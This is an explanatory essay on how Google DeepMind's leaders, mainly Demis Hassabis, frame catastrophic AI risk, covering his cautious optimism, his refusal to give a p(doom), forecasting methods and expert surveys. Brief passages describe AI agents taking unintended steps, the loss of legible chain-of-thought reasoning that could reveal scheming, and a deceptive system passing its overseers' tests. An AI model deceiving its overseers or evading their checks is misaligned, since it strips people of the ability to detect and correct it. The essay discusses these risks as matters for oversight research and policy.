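# Google DeepMind's leaders and the case for measured, scientific talk about AI risk

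## Who leads Google DeepMind and what the dispute over AI catastrophe is about

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Demis Hassabis co-founded it, chairs it, and speaks for it publicly more than anyone else. He believes advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. He also thinks people in his position should describe that danger calmly, as serious but uncertain, and claim no more than the evidence supports. We can call this approach measured framing. Others who take the danger just as seriously think a calm tone is wrong for it. Hassabis's reasons for staying calm are also disputed, because he works for a company that builds the technology.

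### Hassabis and the change of August 2026

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014 (Semafor, *Google DeepMind boss steps down*, 2026). The laboratory became known for its work in games and science. AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 solved the problem of predicting protein structures, which the biographical note to Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) calls a fifty-year grand challenge. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the AlphaFold work, so he has a scientist's standing as well as an executive's when he asks people to treat AI risk as a scientific question.

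Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until the summer of 2026. On 5 August, Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced in Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the unit. Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president under Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. According to 9to5Google (2026), he oversees frontier research, the development of Gemini (Google's family of AI models), and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools.

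In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis told staff that artificial general intelligence (AGI) felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". The announcement came while Google was struggling to keep up with its main rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Reports differ on how much changed. Peers writes in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that very little did, since Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory from day to day. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some employees saw the missing chief executive title as a further loss of influence for a unit that was once independent. The date still matters for anyone weighing what Hassabis says about risk, because until 5 August he was formally responsible for what the laboratory built, and he is now a chair with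 a wider brief and fewer operational duties. If Peers is right, that difference is smaller than the titles suggest.

### The other leaders who speak on risk

Shane Legg, the co-founder who is now chief AGI scientist, was among the first people to use the term AGI. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI capabilities were advancing very fast and must not get ahead of safety. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) summarises the interview in Chinese. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed slowing the release of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, without halting research. Legg thought the idea was worth considering but wanted more discussion of how it would work.

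James Manyika is Google's senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society, according to the company's *Featured authors* page. He heads the DeepMind Institute, a forum for Google and outside researchers, with Legg and Hassabis. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the institute launched on 16 September 2026. Manyika said at the launch that the only AI race Google wants to be in is the race to get the technology right. The institute publishes essays under their authors' names, with a notice that readers should not take them as Google's official view. The notice gives authors some room to speak, and it means that a blunt essay does not commit Google to anything.

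Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah lead safety research at Google DeepMind. Dragan heads AI safety and alignment, and Shah leads a team working on the safety of AGI. Their essay concerns the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People can read this reasoning and look for signs of scheming or deception, so Shah and Dragan want developers to keep it legible. According to 凤凰网, they saw a troubling decline in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and argued that competition may weaken companies' incentive to reverse it and that regulation could help. They think developers can keep building more capable models if they design for transparency from the start, and they did not call for a halt.

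This is an example of measured framing because it raises a specific worry about an identifiable property of a system and proposes a remedy. It also criticizes a competitor's product, so it did Google less harm than the same criticism of Gemini would have.

Lila Ibrahim, the unit's chief AI readiness officer and formerly its first chief operating officer, has been the most direct of the group about extinction. When asked how likely it was, she answered "It's not zero" and said anything more precise would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She added that it would be irresponsible for the company not to talk about existential risk.

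Kavukcuoglu's position in the dispute is the hardest to determine, because he appears to have said little publicly about catastrophic risk since August 2026. He has worked at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep learning team, and now has more direct control over its models than anyone else named here. In a memo to staff, quoted by Axios, he wrote that the mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change" and called for "absolute intention and velocity". His first interview in the new post, The Information's *Exclusive: Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, was billed as a conversation about how Google is carrying out its AI strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive.

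In an interview before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, Kavukcuoglu told the Royal Academy of Engineering that "in many respects, AI is like any other technology", a powerful tool whose impact depends mainly on how people use it. He stressed evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it can go wrong, as the way to build safety into development. He also said that no single organisation has all the perspectives needed to judge a model's risks. The systems of 2026 act far more independently than the ones he was describing, and he did not say in the interview how he regards a system that is more than a tool.

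### What AGI and catastrophe mean

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This standard is demanding because a system that lacks a single ability fails it, even if it outperforms people at nearly everything else. A long 2025 safety paper from Google DeepMind defined AGI more loosely, as systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*. OpenAI has used an economic definition, under which AGI is a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

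The choice of definition affects whose claims about AGI sound reasonable. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Legg rejected both claims. He thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's definition, and he kept his long-standing forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. A strict definition makes announcements of AGI look premature, but systems that fall short of it can still be dangerous, since a model can help someone build a weapon while lacking several abilities that every human brain has.

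Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. The 2025 safety paper counts risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear cases of severe harm, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), but leaves less clear cases to society and "its collective risk tolerance". According to the paper, AGI is expected to carry a potential risk of severe harm.

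Hassabis names two main routes to catastrophe, and he sets them out in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

In cases of **misuse**, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. Hassabis has in mind anyone from a lone individual to a rogue state. Misuse is hard to prevent because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A model with enough knowledge of chemistry to help design a medicine may also be able to help design a poison. Developers therefore have to give researchers access while denying it to people who would use the same system to harm others, which Hassabis called "a really hard conundrum to solve".

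**Loss of control over autonomous systems.** An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended. It carries out long tasks with little supervision and chooses its own intermediate steps, some of which its designers may have forbidden had they foreseen them. In a television interview during an AI summit in India, Hassabis said that more autonomous systems would be more useful but would also have more potential for "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. Keeping bad actors out does not reduce this risk. Reducing it requires a way to understand what a system is doing and to stop it, and Hassabis treats both as unsolved.

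His tone is calm, but he does not believe matters are under control. In the same interview, he doubted that existing institutions were strong enough for what is coming, and he called for international cooperation or at least minimum standards.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The clearest evidence that Hassabis accepts the danger is that he signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. In it, the signatories call for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Legg, Manyika and Ibrahim also signed it, as did Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

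The sentence commits its signatories to less than its reputation suggests. It contains no probability, date or policy. Royle describes it as declaring that the risk should be treated as seriously as nuclear war, which is slightly stronger than the original, because two problems can both be global priorities without being equally grave or likely. Still, nobody who signs it can consistently dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction. Hassabis grants that the danger exists, so his disagreement with people who sound more frightened is about how to discuss it.

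People who agree that a danger exists can still disagree enormously about its size. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed the same sentence as Ibrahim. He has put the odds of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, while she declines to go beyond "not zero". Someone who thinks the odds are one in five has a reason to speak with alarm that someone who thinks they are one in a thousand lacks. Part of the dispute over tone probably comes from disagreement about the size of the risk, which neither side can measure.

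### Hype, alarm and two readings of restraint

Hype means claims about AI's power or benefits that go beyond the evidence. In 2026, for example, Elon Musk told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036". He expects AI and robots to make goods so cheap that work becomes optional and governments pay everyone a high income. Parts of this may come true, but nothing anyone can now measure supports the date or Musk's confidence in it. When Royle put such predictions to Ibrahim, she replied that nobody can really predict what a future state will look like.

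Alarm means talk that presents AI catastrophe as likely or imminent in order to prompt urgent action. In September 2026, a former Google DeepMind researcher warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it could be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). The warning counts as alarm because of its urgency, though the researcher did not claim in it that the outcome was likely.

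Hype is always a fault because, by definition, it goes beyond the evidence, but alarm can be justified. A person who shouts "fire" is raising an alarm whether or not the building is burning, and if it is, they are right to shout. The definitions therefore don't support treating hype and alarm as opposite errors with good sense halfway between them. To show that alarm about AI is a mistake, Hassabis needs to argue either that the evidence does not justify the urgency or that urgent talk does more harm than good.

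People commonly explain his restraint in two ways: he is being cautious because the evidence does not support a stronger claim, or he is avoiding a claim that would harm his reputation or Google's. Neither explanation implies that he is lying, and both could be true at once. He may also speak calmly because he believes governments listen more readily to calm speakers, which is compatible with either explanation.

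Both explanations predict a calm voice and carefully hedged sentences, so his manner alone cannot distinguish them. Someone cautious only because of the evidence would be as sparing with promises of cured diseases as with warnings of disaster, and would speak more strongly about the danger as evidence of it grew. Someone protecting a company's name would have much less reason to do either.

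## The argument from uncertainty to cautious optimism

Hassabis gave the reasons for his stance most fully in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he stopped running Google DeepMind. The essay proposes a US body to test frontier models. Before making the proposal, he argues briefly about how to act when nobody knows what is coming, and concludes that "proceeding with cautious optimism is the sensible and correct strategy".

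Hassabis had made this argument in very similar words a year before the proposal, in an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. An August 2024 interview, PBS's *CEO of Google DeepMind* (2024), already had "cautious optimism" in its title.

Hassabis never sets the argument out as a list, but it comes to this:

1. Nobody knows what advanced AI will do, and the experts disagree.
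2. The stakes are very high in both directions.
3. Hype and alarm both distort decisions.
4. Human ingenuity can solve the technical problems, if people have enough time.

Therefore the right stance is cautious optimism: go ahead, expect success, and build safeguards first.

### What he says and what he leaves to inference

Hassabis writes in the essay that "nobody in the world knows for sure" what will happen next. On the podcast he said that people don't know what these systems will be able to do, how fast they will improve, or how controllable they will be. Some of the problems may turn out easier than researchers expect, and others harder. In a May 2026 talk at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he added that leading scientists would not even agree on a short list of the checks AI needs.

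He is just as explicit about the stakes, which range from cures for diseases, plentiful energy and travel to the stars to the end of civilisation. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would be "really worried for humanity" if nothing like AI were on the way, given climate change, ageing and limited resources. If the world needs AI to solve problems it already has, deciding not to build it is dangerous too.

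Hassabis also states the premise about ingenuity in the essay. He writes that he has always believed human creativity can "solve any problem", and that he is confident people can deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He put it more strongly at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Amodei that the World Economic Forum released as a podcast. He said "I'm sure" the best minds would solve the technical problem if they had time and focus and worked together.

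The premise about hype and alarm is not in the essay, and part of it is an inference, but the half about hype has a clear source. In 2024 Hassabis told the Financial Times that investment in AI had brought hype and "maybe some grifting", and complained that it "clouds the science and the research" (Fortune, 2024). In the same interview, according to Quartz, he said that in a way AI was not hyped enough. So he thought people were exaggerating some things about AI and underrating others.

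The half of the argument about alarm is harder to find in Hassabis's remarks. He comes closest to it in the Stanford talk, where his host asked about the American public's negative view of AI. Hassabis said the public was right to be concerned, but that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and he suggested that some of them might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. He did not say which pronouncements he meant. They could have been about extinction, but they could equally have been about jobs, privacy or the size of technology companies, which the question had mentioned.

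Hassabis's own statements also suggest that he does not oppose urgency. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world must not delay its response to AI as it had with climate change, according to a report reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused him and other executives that year of stirring up fear to win favourable regulation. Hassabis replied, according to NBC Chicago, that the conversation about superintelligent AI had to start early because waiting too long could have grim consequences. In July 2026 he called AI-driven cyberattacks "warning shots" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

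He consistently objects to false certainty. A fairer version of the premise would be that claims that go beyond the evidence distort decisions, whether they overstate the benefits or the risks. That version is easier to defend, and it still allows urgent warnings from people who admit they are unsure.

### Tone, probability and policy

The word "measured" can describe a calm tone, a moderate estimate of the probability of disaster, or a moderate policy. A speaker can have any one of these without the other two, though people tend to assume that they come together.

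Someone can be moderate in tone, in their estimate of a risk or in the remedy they propose without being moderate in all three. A doctor might calmly tell a patient that a tumour will probably kill them and that they need major surgery tomorrow. A campaigner who shouts that AI will probably kill everyone might ask only for more research funding, having decided that nothing stronger could pass.

Amodei thinks the probability of catastrophe is fairly moderate, but he is not calm about it. At Davos he called the situation "such a crisis" that people should devote almost all their effort to getting through it. Yet he also said he was sceptical of "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that nothing can be done or that doom is the most likely outcome. By July he wanted a federal agency that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*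 (2026). Hassabis named the same threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but proposed a less powerful regulator that would begin with voluntary testing.

A moderate probability doesn't imply a moderate policy either. If there is a 5% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million. Most governments would take extreme measures to prevent a certain loss of that size. Whether they should treat an uncertain loss the same way is a further question, but the fact that 5% is a small number doesn't settle it.

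So each part of Hassabis's argument supports less than it may seem to. Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid sounding sure, but it does not show that the probability of catastrophe is low. Hassabis himself has called that probability "probably non-negligible". Someone could accept everything he says about certainty and still want a treaty that stops AI development altogether.

### Whether optimism follows

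The same premises support cautious pessimism just as well. Nobody knows what advanced AI will do, the experts disagree, and the stakes are enormous, so one could conclude that developers should stop until they know more. If anything, the uncertainty is a slightly better reason for pessimism, because people can still find a cure ten years late but nobody can reverse an extinction.

Something else has to tip the balance towards going ahead. One candidate is the claim that the world needs AI for its other problems. But Hassabis weakened that claim himself at Stanford, when he described how he would have developed AI had the choice been his. Researchers would have built AGI slowly, in a shared facility like CERN, and it might have arrived ten years later. In the meantime, specialised systems such as AlphaFold would have gone on producing cures. If he is right about this, much of the benefit doesn't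 depend on reaching AGI soon, and waiting costs less than the podcast argument implies. (People who would die in those ten years of diseases that only AGI could cure would still bear a real cost.)

So the argument depends mostly on the premise about ingenuity. Hassabis's evidence for it is largely historical. He said at Stanford that humanity has "always figured it out when the chips are down". But this record could not include the kind of failure at issue, because nobody would have survived to record it. His own comparison with climate change also counts against "always". He told the Guardian that countries took too long to coordinate a response and that the world is living with the consequences. Scientists had understood the problem for decades, but their ingenuity did not make governments act in time.

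Hassabis's career supports cautious optimism, because he has seen people solve problems that looked hopeless by continuing to work on them. DeepMind's first well-known system learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and for months it could not win a single point at Pong. Hassabis wondered whether the company had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then the system won a point, and before long it was winning whole games. His team later solved the problem of predicting protein structures with only about 150,000 known examples to learn from, when most people thought a solution was at least a decade away.

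Those problems had features that controlling advanced AI may lack, though. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that games suited early research because they have clear objectives and people can practise them safely many times. When DeepMind's system lost at Pong by 21 points to nil, the company lost only time. A team trying to control a system more capable than itself may not be able to fail repeatedly, and it may not know when it has succeeded, because a deceptive system could pass the team's tests. At Davos, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because people can verify the output, whereas a prediction in chemistry may need an experiment. Checking whether an AI system will stay under control in an untested situation seems closer to the chemistry case.

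Current research does not settle whether the technical problems can be solved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a priority, along with ways to verify that a system works as its designers specified. These problems are still open, but they may be solvable. Amodei said at Davos that his company increasingly documents bad behaviour in its models and is trying to correct it by studying their inner workings. He also believes science can teach people to control these systems. All this makes it reasonable to think, though not to be sure, that the technical problems are solvable with enough time.

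Suppose, however, that Hassabis is right to be sure. His premise is still conditional on people having the time, and he writes in the essay that "we aren't doing that". A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *t* be the chance that developers get the time they need, and suppose they succeed 95% of the time if they get it and 50% of the time if they don't. The overall chance of success is then

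0.95 × *t* + 0.50 × (1 − *t*).

The answer is 86% if *t* is 0.8 and 59% if *t* is 0.2. These inputs are made up, but with any similar ones, a person could have complete faith in human ingenuity and still be pessimistic, only because they expected the race to continue.

At Stanford, Hassabis put AGI at about 2030, give or take a year, and described the laboratories as being in a prisoners' dilemma. A laboratory that spends longer on safety loses ground to one that doesn't, so each hurries whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they cooperated. When the moderator at Davos said that everyone should perhaps hope for slower progress, Hassabis replied, "I would prefer that." She pointed out that he and Amodei could do something about it. Amodei had already explained that he thought they couldn't, because rivals abroad were building the same technology and an agreement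 to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

The argument therefore also depends on governments and companies creating the time. The testing body is Hassabis's attempt to make that happen. He told Axios that the signals from the Trump administration were "very positive", but encouraging signals from officials are weak grounds for a forecast.

On a more charitable reading, Hassabis means it when he calls cautious optimism a "strategy", and a strategy doesn't have to rest on a prediction that things will go well. A climber halfway up a cliff may do best to concentrate on the next hold and act as though the top is reachable, whatever the odds. On this reading, the uncertainty matters because it means the outcome still depends on what people do. Hassabis said something close to this at Stanford, where he called the uncertainty "worrying in itself" but added that it also means "nothing is decided".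 However, the climber is already on the cliff, whereas part of the dispute over AI is whether to develop it any further. Hassabis also made a forecast in the Stanford talk, saying he was "very optimistic that we're going to get this right".

### The charge that he leaves the worst outcomes unnamed

Some critics accepted much of the essay but objected to its wording. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, was glad that Hassabis admitted experts disagree. But he was annoyed that Hassabis didn't say what they disagree about, namely, in his view, whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Aaron Scher, a researcher who wants an international halt, made the same complaint, saying that some experts put the chance at 5%, some at 40% and some at 90%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought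 the essay was a good start but said it avoided naming the worst outcomes. He argued that a reader who didn't already know what Hassabis feared could easily conclude that he was worried about jobs.

The text largely supports Mowshowitz. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "catastrophe". Hassabis mentions cybersecurity, nuclear and biological threats, and the need to keep control of advanced systems, but he never describes what would happen if the safeguards failed. He describes the benefits much more concretely.

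At least one informed reader took "experts disagree" to refer to something other than the odds of disaster. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* illustrated the phrase with a public quarrel between Hassabis and LeCun in December 2025 over whether general intelligence is a coherent idea. It then covered other researchers' views of what today's models can do, without discussing the odds of disaster. That reading is legitimate, since experts do disagree about capabilities, but if a publication that covers AI every day can read the phrase this way, a busy legislator can too.

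The omission also matters to the argument, because disagreement among experts is compatible with a danger so large that few people would call themselves optimists about it. Someone who didn't know whom to trust and gave equal weight to Scher's three figures would put the risk at 45%. Adding a fourth expert who put it at zero would lower the average only to about 34%. Neither average is a reliable estimate, because each depends on which experts one picks, but both show that extreme views don't necessarily cancel out to a low risk.

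The best defense of Hassabis is that he named the central danger. He wrote that the world will need robust safeguards "to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", meaning systems that act on their own and build better versions of themselves. He added that progress is outpacing understanding and that the field is not giving itself the time it needs. He also provided for a coordinated slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. An executive trying to hide the risk from the public would have had good reason to leave all of this out, especially the slowdown. Hassabis had also spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and he may have been blunter in private.

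This reply shows that Hassabis didn't conceal the danger from people who already follow the subject, since they know what losing control of a self-improving system could mean. Most other readers don't, and the public institution he was asking for would need their support. He could have told them in one plain sentence about human extinction, like the one he signed in 2023.

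## Why Hassabis gives no probability of catastrophe

Interviewers often ask people who work on AI for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Hassabis doesn't give one. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, he said that a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there". He did not know how other people got theirs, and he thought the notion a little ridiculous. He would say only that the risk is "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible, which he found "pretty sobering" in itself.

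Hassabis had said much the same early in 2024 on the technology podcast Hard Fork. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he took the disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun about the danger as a sign that nobody knows, and he called putting a probability on it nonsense. He added that people should research the risk carefully and not wait until the eve of AGI.

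The question came up again at the Axios AI+ Summit in San Francisco in December 2025. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* quotes him as calling the risk non-zero and precise percentages "nonsense because no one knows", and as saying that if the risk is not zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that". The summary is unsigned and second-hand, and Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) omits the exchange, but the remarks fit what he had said on the two podcasts.

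### Calibration and the Brier score

Hassabis's objection is about precision, and one way to judge a forecaster's probabilities is to check their calibration. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p* they use, the events they assign that probability happen a fraction *p* of the time. For example, it rains on 80% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain.

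The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast *f*, the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, and lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of five days, and it rains on four of them. Each rainy day adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the dry day adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Forecasting 100% every day would score 0.20, and forecasting 50% every day would score 0.25. Forecasting 100% on the four wet days and 0% on the dry one would score a perfect 0. The 80% forecasts were also perfectly calibrated, but they did not distinguish the wet days from the dry one.

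The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who reports *f* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *f* = *q*. So a forecaster who wants a good score should report what they believe.

None of this works for an event that can happen only once. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% and another puts it at 50%. If the century ends without one, that outcome is only 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 times as likely if the first expert was right. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should therefore end up only about 66% confident in the first, even though the first expert's score is far better (0.0025 against 0.25). If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

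Hassabis is right that nobody can show their p(doom) to be well calibrated, but nobody can check "non-negligible" against a track record either. A probability for a one-off event expresses how confident someone is, and a person who says 10% need not think that 9% would be a mistake. Speakers can usually avoid implying too much precision by saying that their number is rough.

### A range in place of a single number

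Imprecise probability is a formal way to express uncertainty without a single number. It represents someone's opinion as a set of probabilities, all of which they regard as compatible with the evidence. The lowest is called the lower probability and the highest the upper probability. The range might be 9% to 11% for someone with very good evidence and 1% to 50% for someone with very little. Hassabis has not described his view this way, but imprecise probability is the natural way to state that view exactly.

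A range is sometimes enough to settle a decision. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of catastrophe, and a government thinks its cost is justified only if the risk falls by more than 0.5 percentage points. The measure is then worthwhile if the current risk is above 1%. If the government's range is 2% to 30%, the measure is worthwhile at every figure in it, and officials don't need to agree on which one is correct. If the range is 0.1% to 30%, the measure is worthwhile at some figures but not others, and the government needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case in the range.

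Taken literally, "non-zero" covers every probability above zero, and no ordinary evidence can narrow that range. Suppose researchers find evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, a range of 1% to 50% becomes roughly 4% to 80%. But a range of "anything above zero" stays unchanged, because as each probability rises, a smaller one rises to take its place. Hassabis told Fridman that researchers should try to define the risks more precisely. To do that, they have to start from a narrower range than "non-zero".

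### People who do give numbers

In 2011, an interviewer asked Shane Legg how likely badly developed AI was to cause human extinction. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century.

Legg gave a more hopeful figure for a different question in 2023, when he told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. The remaining 30% is not a p(doom), because AGI may arrive after 2028 and failing to solve the problem in time would not always end in catastrophe.

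Dario Amodei said of p(doom), "I really hate that term", but in September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Published estimates go as high as 99.99%, the figure given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks any figure is a wild guess, but he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

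Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but he agrees with much of what Hassabis says about such estimates. He told CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He and Hassabis seem to differ mainly over whether a guess is worth stating.

### What the expert surveys measure

The latest survey of experts to ask directly about a global AI catastrophe appears to be the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The ninth wave asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

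| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Hassabis expects AGI at about that time, so the right-hand column is closer to the future he foresees, although his definition of AGI covers only cognitive abilities. The experts disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The question also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

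The probability of catastrophe depends heavily on what counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or a less tangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, according to *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A reader who saw only "10%" and "catastrophic" could easily mistake this for a forecast of extinction.

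The most familiar figure still comes from an older survey. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 AI researchers and heard back from 2,778. It asked some of them how likely they thought progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. When researchers put a similar question to a self-selected audience at Harvard, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%.

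Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the framing of such questions promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that several versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%, and that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the subject. This is good evidence that worried specialists did not inflate the result. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may partly be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

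Even close agreement among estimates would not show that anyone knows the answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 241 language models the same question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. The models probably agree because they learned from much of the same writing, including the published guesses.

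All this supports Hassabis's doubts about any single figure. The surveys are still useful because they show that many informed people do not consider the risk tiny. Some of the panel's other forecasts will be testable. For example, its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Accurate forecasts on such questions would be a reason to trust the panel only somewhat more on extinction, since no one has a record of forecasting anything comparable.

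### What "non-zero" leaves open

A risk of one in a million and a risk of one in two are both non-zero. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in the first case and four billion in the second. Listeners can take "non-zero" to mean whichever figure suits what they already believe, so two people with opposite views can both think Hassabis agrees with them.

"Non-negligible" is better because it rules out any risk too small to bother with. But it has no agreed numerical meaning, whereas the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, publishes a probability range for each of its likelihood terms. Hassabis also qualified it with "probably". His remark about devoting significant resources to the problem suggests that he puts the risk well above one in a million, though listeners have to infer this.

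Royle reported that Hassabis's colleague Lila Ibrahim attributed her own refusal to go beyond "not zero" to "the engineer in me". But engineers routinely estimate the chance of failure. They can do it well for aircraft because they have records of how parts fail, and nobody has such records for superintelligence. When the data are poor, an engineer would normally report a wider range of probabilities.

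Hassabis does give numerical estimates for another unprecedented event, the arrival of AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to dig.watch's *The Day After AGI*. Versolexis' *Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution* quotes him as saying he has "a probability distribution around the timings". At the same Axios event where he dismissed percentages for doom, he said AGI was five to ten years away. Experts also disagree about when AGI will arrive, so disagreement alone can't make a number nonsense.

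Hassabis can watch AI systems improve from year to year, and in 2031 everyone will be able to see whether AGI has arrived. He has no similar trend to follow for catastrophe, so it makes sense for him to be much less sure about its probability than about AGI's timing. But he could express that uncertainty with a range much wider than the "five to ten years" he gives for AGI.

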